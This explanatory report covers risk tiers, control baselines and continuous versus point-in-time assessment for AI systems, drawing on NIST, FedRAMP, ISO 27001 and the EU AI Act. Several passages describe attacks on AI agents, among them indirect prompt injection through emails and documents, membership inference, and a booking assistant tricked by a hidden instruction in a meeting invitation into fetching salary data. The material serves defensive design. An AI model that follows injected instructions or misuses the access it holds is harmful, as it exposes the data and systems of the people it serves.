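# Risk-tiered security controls for AI systems, and continuous versus point-in-time assessment

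## What are security controls, risk tiers and assessments?

Risk-tiered security is a way of deciding how much protection each computer system needs. An organisation sorts its systems into classes by the harm a failure could cause, and each class requires its own set of protective measures. A payment network, for example, needs far more of them than a public events calendar. Someone then has to check that the measures work, which can mean examining the system once and writing a report, or testing it repeatedly while it runs. Companies and government agencies worked this way long before they used AI, and nearly all of their vocabulary also applies to systems built around AI models.

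### The basic terms

A *security control* is a technical, physical or organisational measure that protects a system or its information. Many of the field's terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which keeps a public glossary. Most of its definitions of *security control* list three things to protect: confidentiality (only the right people can read the information), integrity (nobody alters it without permission) and availability (it is there when people need it). Hotel fire safety is an everyday parallel for this term and the ones that follow. A bedroom smoke alarm is a control, and so is the rule that staff keep the corridors clear.

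A *risk tier* is a group of systems with similar risk. A system's tier determines the controls or scrutiny it receives. Fire codes, for example, treat a garden shed, a family house and a 300-room hotel differently because a fire in each would endanger a different number of people.

A *control baseline* is the starting set of controls for one tier, like the list of fire measures that every large hotel must have before anyone looks at the particular building. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* has three for security, one each for systems of low, moderate and high impact. The word "starting" matters. As NIST's *control baseline* entry has it, the baseline is where *tailoring* begins, meaning that the organisation adds, removes or adjusts controls to fit the system and records its reasons. A hotel with a thatched roof needs more than the standard list. (Engineers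 also use "baseline" for an approved snapshot of a system's hardware and software, which is a different thing.)

An *assessment* is the testing or evaluation of controls. An inspector who holds a smoke source under the alarm to check whether it sounds is assessing it. An *audit* is more formal than an assessment. It is an independent, documented examination against stated criteria. For example, an auditor might compare the hotel's alarm-test log with the fire code. NIST's *audit* entry allows for internal audits, so the auditor can come from inside the organisation. An *independent assessor* is an outside party that tests an organisation's security claims.

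Finally, *authorization* is a named person's or body's decision to accept a system's risk and let it operate. For example, the hotel's director signs the opening order knowing that one staircase is narrower than she would like. For security management, NIST's *authorization* entry describes a senior official who explicitly accepts the risk. Assessors supply evidence, but the official makes the decision and may authorize a system with known weaknesses. The word also covers the access rights of a user or program, for which "permission" is clearer.

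### Design, implementation and effectiveness

To say that a control "works" can mean several things. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, splits the matter into three questions. The federal audit manual that contains GAO's *FISCAM Security Management Questionnaire* (2026) defines them as follows:

- Design: could the control, alone or together with others, achieve its objective and deal with the risk?
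- Implementation: does the control exist, and have people put it into operation?
- Operating effectiveness: did the control do its job during the period under audit?

A security control can fail in its design, implementation or operation. For example, a filter meant to stop a customer-service chatbot from revealing account numbers is badly designed if it recognises only numbers written in digits and misses those spelled out in words. A well-designed filter fails in implementation if the developers connect it to the website but forget the phone app. Even if the filter is in place everywhere, it fails in operation if an engineer switches it off for two weeks to trace a fault.

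GAO's *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness* states that a control cannot operate effectively if it was poorly designed or never properly implemented. Proof that the chatbot's filter ran every day of the year therefore does little to show that the filter is effective if it looks for the wrong thing. Under the definition in NIST's *security control assessment* entry, a control must be implemented correctly, operate as intended and also be "producing the desired outcome", which a badly designed control can fail to do even when it runs exactly as intended.

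The questions also require different evidence. An assessor can judge a design from documents and confirm implementation by looking at the system at a single point in time. To judge operating effectiveness, an auditor needs evidence covering a period of time, which shows whether staff or machines applied the control when they should have, and how consistently. According to GAO, auditors may assess design alone, or design and implementation, where the purpose of the audit allows it. Two systems can therefore both have "passed an assessment" when only one has any evidence that a control worked in operation.

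### What an attacker can target in an AI system

Security controls must protect the whole *configured system*, meaning a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources and surrounding safeguards, because a flaw in any of these can compromise the rest. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, hosts the AI Exchange, an open guide to AI security by more than 170 experts. The guide's *AI Security Overview* warns that a security finding about a model does not automatically hold for the application around it. Its *General controls* lists twelve AI-specific assets, including some that are easy to forget, such as test data and experiment records.

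Six targets matter most for what follows. Two concern *agents*, AI systems that can take actions, such as sending an email, without a person approving each one.

| Target | What an attacker may do | What ordinary IT security covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) | Steal or alter them | Access control, encryption and logging on the machines that hold them | Imitation of the model from a large collection of its answers |
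| Training data | Read it, or plant false examples | Database security and checks on suppliers | Clues in the model's answers about whose records it learned from |
| Prompts (the user's input and the developer's standing instructions) | Read them, or override the instructions | Encryption in transit and protection of logs | Wording that persuades the model to ignore its instructions |
| Retrieved content (documents that the system looks up to answer a question) | Plant a document, or obtain one without permission | Permissions on the original files | Commands hidden in a document that the model reads |
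| Tools (functions that the model can call) | Trigger them, or tamper with what they return | Secure coding, isolation and authentication between services | A genuine call to a tool, made for an attacker's purpose |
| Agent permissions | Borrow the agent's access | Minimal rights and credentials that expire | An agent that misuses rights it legitimately holds |

Attackers can often get the same information through either a conventional attack or one specific to AI. For example, someone who wants to know whether a patient's file was in a hospital model's training data could break into the database, a threat that conventional defences address. They could also query the finished model with the patient's details and study its responses. Security specialists call this a membership inference attack, and securing the database does not prevent it.

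A company's ordinary security controls can fail to cover the content an AI system retrieves. Before a chatbot can search a company's files, software usually cuts them into passages and copies those into a separate index. OWASP AI Exchange reports that such an index rarely enforces the same document-by-document permissions as the original store. An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary spreadsheet can then get its contents by asking the chatbot. Deleting a document also does not automatically remove the copied passages.

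NIST expects existing practice to handle most of this. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, a set of slides from September 2025, predicted that controls for AI would "largely be similar" to those for any software. NIST is writing a series of overlays, which are ready-made adaptations of its control catalogue. A draft outline from January (NIST, 2026) assumes that the organisation already has the ordinary moderate baseline in place. None of the eleven sample controls in the outline's summary table needs new wording, only added explanation, for instance that the principle of granting only the minimum access rights applies to models and data pipelines as well as to people. The outline deals with predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures, so it offers little guidance on chatbots or agents. In October NIST renamed the project after an executive order told federal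 agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and its page is now called NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026).

A count of published threats supports the same conclusion. In *The True Nature of Most Threats Behind AI-ML*, Abdullah Garcia reviewed six industry catalogues and judged 27 of 42 general AI threats to be extensions of long-standing data-security problems. He judged four of the 70 threats listed for agents to be specific to agents. Garcia, a security architect at a bank, was giving his own opinion, and he counted prompts and model weights as "data", a definition so broad that a high share is unsurprising. Established remedies may also not work against a threat that extends an old problem.

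The opposing view is strongest on that second point. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that older cybersecurity practice alone cannot fully address the threats around the most capable AI systems. Three of them work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, as the paper discloses, and the paper's recommendations would enlarge that company's market. The two positions are compatible. An organisation with sound ordinary security already has most of the controls in place, but the remaining work includes some problems that nobody has fully solved.

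### What strains older practice

Ordinary software usually responds the same way to the same input, so a passed test is good evidence about the next run. A language model usually picks each piece of text at random from a set of likely candidates, so the same question can get different answers. If a trick has a 1% chance of defeating a chatbot's safeguards on each independent try, the chance that *n* tries all fail is 0.99ⁿ. A tester who tries it 50 times has about a 60% chance of never seeing it work, while an attacker who tries it 500 times has a better than 99% chance of getting through at least once. OWASP AI Exchange therefore treats testing as a description of a model's behaviour, not proof of correctness, and advises testers to record the model version, configuration, test data and assumed attacker with every result.

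The second difficulty is that many organisations send requests to a model run by a provider, which may replace or retrain it. Unless the provider offers a fixed version, the system's behaviour can change without an entry in the customer's change log, and evidence gathered before the change may no longer hold. A customer who installs a supplier's update to conventional software at least knows the date of the change. The customer of a hosted model remains responsible for its prompts, its retrieved data, the permissions of its tools and its monitoring. When the customer cannot operate a control itself, OWASP AI Exchange recommends writing the control into the supplier's obligations and then checking the evidence the supplier provides.

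Hidden instructions are even harder to guard against. Programmers have long kept commands separate from data. A well-built database query, for example, treats whatever a visitor types into a form as text to store, not as a command. A language model has no such firm boundary, because instructions and data reach it in one stream of text. An attacker with no access to the system can therefore put a command in an email, web page or shared document that someone's AI assistant may later read. This is called *indirect prompt injection*.

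Filters and training reduce the risk without removing it, and OWASP AI Exchange tells designers to assume that some injections will succeed. The sensible response is to limit the damage. An injected instruction can leak secrets only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model has access to sensitive data, and the system can send data out. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and confidential files but cannot send anything outside the company does not meet the last condition. The surrounding software has to enforce that block, because the attacker's text can contradict an instruction in the prompt that forbids sending data.

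### How much security, and how often to check it

An organisation with an AI system must decide how much security to give it, using tiers and baselines, and how often to check that the security holds. Checks range from a *point-in-time assessment*, an examination whose result describes the system on one date or over one fixed period, to *continuous verification*, the repeated testing of controls on a schedule and after changes.

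Choosing a system's controls does not settle how often to assess them. One NIST requirement, which CSF Tools' *Security Assessment* page reproduces, obliges organisations to assess their security but lets each one set the frequency. For example, a hospital might put an AI model that helps to set drug doses in its highest tier, with strict access rules, an isolated network and a pharmacist who approves every dose, and bring in assessors each January. Its canteen chatbot, which answers questions about the menu, might sit in the lowest tier with three or four controls, yet a script might test all of them every night because the test costs almost nothing and the chatbot's provider changes the model without notice. The hospital could swap the two schedules without changing either system's controls. It may well decide to check its riskiest systems most often, but it needs separate reasons for that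 decision.

Running a control continuously is also different from testing it continuously. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a guide from the US research institute RAND, sorts safeguards into 15 families and places 11 of them in every phase of a system's life, from design to daily operation. This specifies when safeguards must be present, but an input filter can screen every message for a year without anyone testing whether it still catches an attack.

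## How do established security frameworks match controls to risk?

US federal agencies use the most prescriptive of the common methods. They rate how much harm a security failure could do, then tailor the baseline set of controls for that rating. Many companies instead follow the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 or the NIST Cybersecurity Framework, both of which leave the choice of controls largely to the organisation.

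### How an agency rates a system

An agency first lists the types of information in the system. Under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), usually called FIPS 199, it then rates the harm that could follow from losing the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each type:

- Low: limited harm. The agency can still do its main work, though noticeably less well.
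- Moderate: serious harm, such as significant financial loss or injuries that do not threaten life.
- High: severe or catastrophic harm. The agency may be unable to perform a primary function, or people may die.

FIPS 199 gives the example of a system that a contracting office uses for large purchases. The system holds sensitive details of contracts not yet open to bidders, along with routine administrative records. Managers rate the two types of information separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the system takes the higher rating for each.

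| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract information | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Administrative records | Low | Low | Low |
| Whole system | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

A companion standard, FIPS 200, then gives the whole system the highest value in the bottom row, so the purchasing system is moderate. NIST calls this method the high water mark. A single high rating in any column would make the whole system high.

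NIST justifies the rule on the grounds that a failure in one kind of protection can lead to failures in others. Someone who steals an administrator's password to read the contract files can probably change or delete them too, so protecting only their confidentiality would make little sense.

The rating measures impact and leaves out likelihood. Two systems with the same data and purpose get the same rating even if one is connected to the public internet and the other is on an isolated network. Agencies consider threats and vulnerabilities later, when they adjust the controls. Managers may raise a rating that looks too low. In another FIPS 199 example, the managers of a power plant raise the confidentiality rating of its control system from low to moderate because a breach could disclose information about the system as well as the data in it.

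### From the rating to a list of controls

NIST draws its three security baselines from its catalogue of controls, SP 800-53. The low baseline has 149 entries, the moderate 287 and the high 370, according to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an online reference tool. These totals include "enhancements", which strengthen a basic control. For example, all three baselines require an organisation to manage user accounts. The moderate and high baselines also require it to disable accounts that are no longer needed, and only the high baseline requires it to monitor for unusual account use. A separate privacy baseline applies whatever the system's level.

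The step from low to moderate is the largest, adding 138 entries. Of these, 28 cover access control, including the principle of least privilege (giving each user only the access the job requires). If an agency wrongly rates a system low, the system can therefore lack ordinary protections.

The contracting office now has 287 controls for its purchasing system and starts to tailor them. NIST describes six activities:

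1. Identify common controls. If the building already has guards and locked server rooms, the purchasing system inherits those controls and its owner does not have to provide them again.
2. Remove what does not apply. A system without wireless connections does not need the wireless controls. The office may also drop a requirement to coordinate its contingency plan with related plans, because that requirement supports only availability, which the office rated low.
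3. Choose compensating controls. An office too small to divide a sensitive task between two people might audit the work more often instead.
4. Fill in the blanks. Many controls leave a value open, such as how many days an account can stay unused before someone disables it.
5. Add controls for threats that the baseline does not cover.
6. Write down any further detail that engineers need to implement the controls.

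The office must account for every control in the baseline. If it drops one, it records the reason in the system's security plan, which the responsible officials approve. It cannot drop a control that the law requires, and NIST does not accept arbitrary removals.

NIST states that its baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time). An organisation that expects either will probably need to add controls, even to the 370 entries in the high baseline. The AI overlays that NIST is drafting do some of this tailoring in advance.

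### FedRAMP's Classes A to D

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting the cloud services that agencies buy, long labelled those services Low, Moderate or High. In June 2026 it launched rules that replace the labels with four Certification Classes.

| Class | What FedRAMP considers it adequate for | Nearest earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| A | Pilots, testing and uses with negligible risk, such as handling public information | FedRAMP Ready |
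| B | Most low-impact systems | Low |
| C | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Moderate |
| D | Most systems at any impact level, except those with classified information | High |

A class describes how much evidence the provider has agreed to supply, how often and in what depth, whereas the older impact level describes the harm that an agency could suffer. FedRAMP warns that a class does not show how secure a service is. Many providers with excellent security choose Class A or B because the evidence for a higher class is expensive to produce and they want to keep government prices close to commercial ones.

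The contracting office would still rate its own system moderate and then look for services to build it from. A Class C service would normally come with enough evidence. According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, the office could also use a service in a lower class if it added compensating controls or restricted the information that reaches it.

Providers can enter the government market through Class A, for which FedRAMP (2026) accepts applicants that have passed another recognised assessment in the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II audit, which examines how a company's controls operated over a period. On 20x, FedRAMP's newer and more automated route, a provider has 12 months to begin moving to a higher class once its Class A service has a federal customer. For the older route, FedRAMP still lists SP 800-53 controls for each class other than A. The Class B list has about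 155 entries, close to the 149 in NIST's low baseline.

FedRAMP now calls its own approval a "certification" instead of an "authorization", which avoids confusion with an agency's authorization, its decision to let a system operate. But the new class names may still confuse buyers. When FedRAMP (2026) announced the opening dates for applications in July, it described Class C as replacing the Moderate impact level. A hurried buyer could conclude that any moderate system needs Class C, which FedRAMP's guidance contradicts.

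### Frameworks without a fixed baseline

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation identifies its own risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and compares them with criteria it has set itself. It decides which controls it needs, then checks them against the standard's Annex A, a list of 93 controls in the 2022 edition, to make sure it has not overlooked any. The standard does not define impact levels or a set of controls for each level.

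The organisation lists the controls it considers necessary in a Statement of Applicability, along with its reasons for choosing them and whether they are in place. The statement also gives a reason for leaving out any control in Annex A. For example, a company that writes no software can give that as its reason for excluding the controls on secure coding.

A company under ISO/IEC 27001 starts with its risks and justifies its whole selection of controls, rather than starting with a list and justifying departures from it, as a federal agency does. The company avoids controls for risks it doesn't face, but no outside rule stops it from underestimating a risk and choosing inadequate controls. Two companies can hold the same certificate with different controls, so a customer needs to read the Statement of Applicability and check which parts of the business the certificate covers.

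The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is even less prescriptive. Its current version, from 2024, lists desired outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation manages access permissions and applies least privilege, but the framework does not prescribe a baseline for achieving it. An organisation describes the outcomes it achieves now and those it wants, then picks controls to close the gap, often from SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001. The framework's four "Tiers" describe how rigorously an organisation manages cybersecurity risk, not how much risk each system poses.

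### Does the highest-rating rule over-protect?

The high water mark can require controls that a system hardly needs. For example, a storm warning service's content is public, but people could die if the service went down, so the agency rates the impact of losing availability as high. The agency must then start from the full high baseline, including controls whose only purpose is to keep information secret.

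NIST allows for this in tailoring. An agency can downgrade a control that supports a single objective if that objective is rated lower than the system overall, a risk assessment supports the change and the system's security information stays protected. The purchasing system lost its planning requirement this way. NIST's list of candidates for downgrading includes 39 controls and enhancements that support only availability, but just ten for confidentiality alone and seven for integrity alone. An agency could therefore downgrade far more controls for an archive of secret files that nobody needs urgently than for the storm-warning service.

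How much of the remainder is waste depends on whether failures spread from one security objective to another. An attacker who steals a password from the storm-warning service could use it to shut the service down, so controls that protect its secrets also protect its availability. NIST's argument seems sound for most controls, and the excess is modest for an agency that tailors them, but an agency that skips tailoring has to implement the full set.

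### Do owners rate their own systems too low?

A system's owner has a reason to prefer a low rating, because a high one means implementing and documenting 221 more controls. The owner often has a say in the rating. At the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned electricity company, the owner helps decide the rating and signs it, according to TVA OIG's *Information Systems Categorization Process* (2019).

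The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is an example of how widespread low ratings can be. DOT OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, found that the FAA's air traffic arm had until recently never rated any system high, although many of its systems provide safety-critical services. In August 2017 the FAA told managers that it was re-rating 61 of them as high. Many owners appealed, and 50 systems ended up high, according to DOT OIG's *Audit Initiated of FAA's System Security Re-Categorizations*. Owners may have appealed to avoid work, but some may have been right, since 11 of the systems did not end up high.

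A corrected rating does not protect a system until someone implements the controls. AIN (2026), an aviation news outlet, reports that a 2021 audit found the FAA had not held owners responsible for closing the gaps. AVweb's *FAA Audit* reports that when auditors examined 45 high-impact systems in 2026, 1,836 of 16,245 required protections (about 11%) were still not fully in place.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a system in which patient advocates record veterans' complaints and through which users can open medical records. VA OIG's *Audit of Security and Access Controls for the Patient Advocate Tracking System-Replacement* (2026) reports that a privacy assessment in January 2023 recommended a high rating for the system, but officials kept it at low. They did not reassess the system when it moved to a new cloud platform that November. The VA raised the rating to moderate only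 after the auditors brought up the issue in March 2025.

The VA had treated the system as a minor application that inherits controls from its host platform. Its procedures allow this only for systems rated low or moderate, so a high rating would have ruled this out. The VA may therefore have had an incentive to avoid a high rating, but the auditors do not report a motive, and the system's owner could not justify the missed reassessment.

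The auditors also found that staff who did not need medical records could open them, and that an account unused for over a year was still active. NIST's low baseline includes neither least privilege nor the disabling of unused accounts. A correct rating would have added least privilege to the list of controls, but it would not have ensured that the control worked. When a local coordinator set one user's account to hide medical records, the setting did not work, and the user could still see them a month later.

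Removing access to medical records through the system would also reduce the harm a breach could cause, and it would be cheaper than adding controls. In VA OIG's survey of the system's users, 89% said that losing this access would not affect their jobs. The auditors asked the VA to consider whether it still needed the feature.

Other systems never get a rating. TVA OIG judged parts of the electricity company's categorisation process effective, but found 75 websites, 19 privacy-related systems and 46 components of larger systems that nobody had categorised. Staff blamed a backlog. NIST advises revisiting each rating at least every three years, but the company had put off three reviews because it had rated those systems low. A system wrongly rated low could therefore wait longer for the review that might correct its rating.

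Mistakes also come from carelessness. NARA OIG, the inspector general of the US National Archives, found system owners using incomplete FIPS 199 paperwork or none, which could lead to over-protection as easily as under-protection. These audits show that errors can last for years, and that the FAA and the VA corrected theirs only after outside auditors stepped in. They can't be used to estimate how common wrong ratings are, because inspectors general tend to look where they expect trouble.

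### Can risk scores mislead?

Many organisations score risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid that gives a rating to each combination of likelihood and severity. The scales are ordinal, meaning they rank levels without showing the distance between them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) noted that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions, and showed mathematically how they can lead to worse ones.

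Take a grid with two levels on each side. A likelihood below 50% counts as low, and so does a loss below $500,000. A risk that is low on both counts gets a low rating, and a risk that is high on one count gets a medium rating. Now compare two risks:

- A 35% chance of losing $400,000, an average loss of $140,000. The grid rates it low.
- A 10% chance of losing $650,000, an average loss of $65,000. The grid rates it medium.

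An organisation that follows the matrix will deal first with the risk whose average loss is less than half that of the other. These errors become more frequent when larger losses are less likely, which is common because minor incidents usually outnumber disasters. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that works through Cox's proof, explains that a random ranking can outperform the matrix under those conditions.

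Risk matrices still have defenders. Talbot (2018) accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but values the grids for producing timely workshop results and presenting them. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though critical overall, acknowledges their appeal when an organisation has little or no data. An organisation may also have good reason to put the $650,000 loss first, for instance if that loss would bankrupt it. It should then state openly that average loss is the wrong measure, instead of relying on where the grid's lines happen to fall.

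Cox's criticism of risk matrices mostly does not apply to the FIPS 199 rating, which leaves out likelihood. The rating takes the highest of several ordinal values, which is legitimate, unlike multiplying them. An agency can still run into the problem later if it uses a matrix to decide which controls to drop or add. The problem is more serious under ISO/IEC 27001, where the organisation's own risk assessment determines the whole selection of controls. The standard does not require a matrix, so a company with usable figures can compare estimated probabilities and losses directly.

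## What should decide an AI system's risk tier?

An organisation can base an AI system's tier on the harm a failure would cause, the authority the system holds, its exposure to untrusted input or the strength of its likely attacker. FIPS 199 uses harm alone, which suits a database that only answers queries. But an AI agent may also spend money, delete files and read messages from strangers, so two agents with equally important jobs can give an attacker very different opportunities.

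### What each basis misses

Harm is the damage the system would cause by doing its job badly or stopping. Suppose an assistant books meetings for a company. If it fails, people turn up in the wrong room, so it gets a low harm rating. But to arrange the meetings, it has permission to read and send email for all 400 employees, and an attacker who controls it can use all of that access. A careful reviewer might notice this by asking what someone could do with the assistant's permissions, but she would then be rating its authority rather than harm.

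Authority covers the tools a system can call, the money it can move and whether anyone can undo what it does. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, sorts an agent's actions into four classes: no outside effect, automatically reversible, reversible only with effort or compensation, and irreversible. Industry leaders, officials and other experts who ranked AI security priorities for Gekker and colleagues placed better frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance. However, a rating based on authority alone would be low for a tool that advises ambulance dispatchers which call to answer first. The tool cannot send an ambulance, but a busy dispatcher may follow its advice, and a mistake could be fatal.

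Exposure is how easily outsiders can get text, images or files, and any instructions hidden in them, to the model. An agent that takes requests only from a company's own engineers has little exposure, even if it can delete the company's main database. One misunderstood request could lead to that deletion without any attacker. If systems were ranked by exposure alone, this agent would rank below a public chatbot that answers questions about a canteen menu.

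Attackers range from bored teenagers to foreign intelligence services, and their strength helps to decide how demanding security tests should be, but it doesn't measure the risk of accidents. A system that decides who receives housing benefit may face no powerful attackers and still cut off thousands of families through an ordinary error. Srivastava adds that a system can cause harm while meeting every requirement, for instance by correctly applying a harmful policy.

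### How to combine them

Using the four ratings in pairs makes more sense than taking the highest of them, which would put every public chatbot in the top tier because anyone can type into it. Harm and authority indicate how much damage is possible, while exposure and attacker strength indicate how likely someone is to cause it deliberately. An organisation could start with the higher of the harm and authority ratings, then go up one tier if exposure and attacker strength are both at least moderate. Under this rule, the menu chatbot would stay in the lowest tier, and the meeting assistant, dispatch tool, database agent and benefits system would reach the highest.

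This rule is a matter of judgement, and so are the published alternatives. Srivastava's rules for how closely to monitor a system also start with the severity of the consequences, and he acknowledges that nobody has validated the rules.

Safeguards should not lower the harm rating. If adding a filter moved a system to a lower tier, the organisation would check the filter less carefully because it had assumed the filter worked. Srivastava avoids this by classifying consequences as if no controls existed. Limits on permissions are harder to classify, because a cap on refunds, for example, is a safeguard but also defines what an agent can do. The cap can reasonably count towards the authority rating if the payment system enforces it, but not if it exists only in the agent's prompt.

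### The refund agent

An online shop runs a customer-service agent on a model hosted by an outside provider. Customers log in and type their questions. The agent reads their accounts and past orders, looks up the returns policy and can refund up to $50 per order without a person's approval. The payment system enforces that limit and allows the agent 100 refunds a day, so it can pay out at most $5,000 a day.

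| Basis | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Moderate | A fault could show one customer another's address and orders, and nobody can undo that |
| Authority | Low | The shop could easily absorb a loss of $5,000 |
| Exposure | High | Anyone can open an account and write to the agent |
| Attacker strength | Low | A $50 refund mostly attracts individual customers trying tricks they found online |

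The higher of the harm and authority ratings is moderate. The agent is highly exposed, but its likely attackers are weak, so it stays in the moderate tier.

Two defensible schemes can put almost the same system in different tiers. Srivastava treats his own invented refund agent more strictly. He rates the disclosure of another customer's data as moderate in severity, but his method applies stricter rules to any irreversible harm. His agent faces those rules because of the data it reads, regardless of how much it can refund.

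### The EU AI Act's risk classes

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, sorts AI systems into four classes. The examples below come mostly from National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, and the dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| Class | Examples | What the Act requires | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; most emotion recognition at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this | Since 2 February 2025. Since 2 December 2026 for AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
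| High-risk | Recruitment; credit scoring; safety components of medical devices | Strict rules on design, documentation and monitoring | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| Transparency | Chatbots; deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI or AI-made content | Since 2 August 2026. Older generative systems had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |
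| Minimal risk | Most other AI | Almost nothing | Not applicable |

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. An amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them, partly because the technical standards companies need were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, since the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and those rules depend on what a model can do.

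A system can become high-risk through product safety law or through its use. The product route covers an AI system that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment before sale. The amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. In a lift, for example, AI that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would qualify, but AI that only shortens waiting times would not.

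The other route covers specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A provider can exempt a system with one of these uses if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. Adding a human reviewer is not enough to take a system out of the high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published this non-binding draft in May, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded gave the end of 2026 as the target for the final version.

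### Why intended use is a poor guide to security

Under the draft guidelines, intended purpose is "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system in the eight listed areas is high-risk. Regulators look for that purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a provider markets a tool for almost any task and doesn't consistently rule out the listed uses, the tool may be high-risk. The European Commission would not accept a disclaimer in the terms of service if the advertising promoted those uses.

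Attackers, however, do not keep to a system's intended purpose. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside that purpose, so an agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions does not affect whether it is high-risk. The refund agent must tell customers they are dealing with AI, but issuing refunds is not a listed use, so its class would be the same whether its refund limit was $50 or $50,000. By contrast, a bank's model for scoring personal loan applicants is high-risk even if it reads only figures from the bank's own records and outsiders can barely reach it.

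That is reasonable for a law meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, since an unfair credit score can do serious damage without an attacker. But the Act's cybersecurity requirements for AI systems apply only to the high-risk class. A shop that used the refund agent's legal class as its security tier would under-protect it, so the agent needs a separate security rating.

In its new ban on AI that generates intimate images without consent, the European Union takes account of misuse and the strength of safeguards, not only intended use. The ban also covers systems meant for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

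### How consistently do people classify AI systems?

appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023) tested the classes on 106 AI systems for ordinary business functions such as marketing and accounting. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, worked from drafts of the law. It judged 19 systems high-risk, 44 low-risk and one possibly prohibited, but could not settle the class of the other 42. Among 14 customer-service systems, four were high-risk, six low-risk and four unclear.

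The high-risk share could have been from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases were classified. appliedAI expected companies to choose the high-risk class when in doubt, but its discussions with EU institutions suggested that most of the unclear systems could be low-risk. One source of doubt was the meaning of "safety component", which the 2026 amendment has since clarified.

A newer study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the final law. A language model classified 2,451 uses of AI by 628 German startups from public descriptions, and legal experts reviewed the results. They could not classify 69 of the startups (11%) because information was missing or the answer depended on how customers would use the product. The two studies covered different kinds of systems, so this result does not show that the law has become clearer since 2023.

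Of the remaining 559 startups, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute concludes that the Commission was too optimistic in 2021 when it expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. But that estimate was a share of applications, while the institute classified each startup by its riskiest use, and the startups had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and spread at random, about a quarter of startups with four uses would have at least one. High-risk uses probably cluster in certain startups, so the true share is probably higher than 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range.

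In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) built an online questionnaire for classifying AI systems under the Act and tested it with 78 employees of a large industrial company. Eleven used it with researchers present, and half of those who answered a follow-up question felt confident using it on their own. The other 67 worked alone, and 21 of them had difficulty with particular questions. Nine of the 21 mentioned the question about product safety laws and independent assessments, which requires knowledge that few engineers have.

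Some of the employees the researchers observed also made mistakes when checking for prohibited uses, because they considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for. A security tester should consider misuse, but doing so leads to the wrong class under most of the Act's rules. An organisation that asks the same staff for a legal class and a security tier should therefore ask for them separately.

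The most direct test of consistency would be to have several people independently classify the same systems, but none of these studies did this. Srivastava has proposed such a test for his own method but has not run it. An organisation can run a small version itself by having two people rate each system separately, write down their reasons and discuss any differences.

### When a low-tier assistant reaches a high-tier system

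Suppose a company gives its low-tier room-booking assistant access to the payroll system so that it can see who is on leave. The easiest way is to let the assistant use an account that can read every personnel file. An attacker could then hide an instruction in a meeting invitation and get the assistant to fetch someone's salary. Security specialists call a program that outsiders can trick into misusing its access a *confused deputy*. The assistant now belongs in the payroll system's tier because it has more authority, even though its job is the same.

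The European Commission's draft guidelines on legal classes would likewise treat several AI systems as a single system if together they influence a decision in one of the high-risk areas. This includes agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A component with a purely procedural role could keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and does not materially influence the outcome.

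BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues that this would severely weaken the Act's risk-based approach, because a component that is exempt on its own could lose the exemption once it joins a larger system. BSA has a stake in this, since its members would bear much of the cost, but security tiers have a similar problem. If every system connected to a top-tier system also moved into the top tier, a company whose systems all share a login service could end up with all of them there, and the tiers would no longer help it set priorities.

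The company can usually avoid this by narrowing the connection. The assistant could call a function that returns only "available" or "on leave" for a given person and date, instead of opening personnel files. The payroll system would enforce that restriction, and the function would belong to the payroll system's tier. The assistant could then stay in a low tier, because an attacker could get only leave dates through it.

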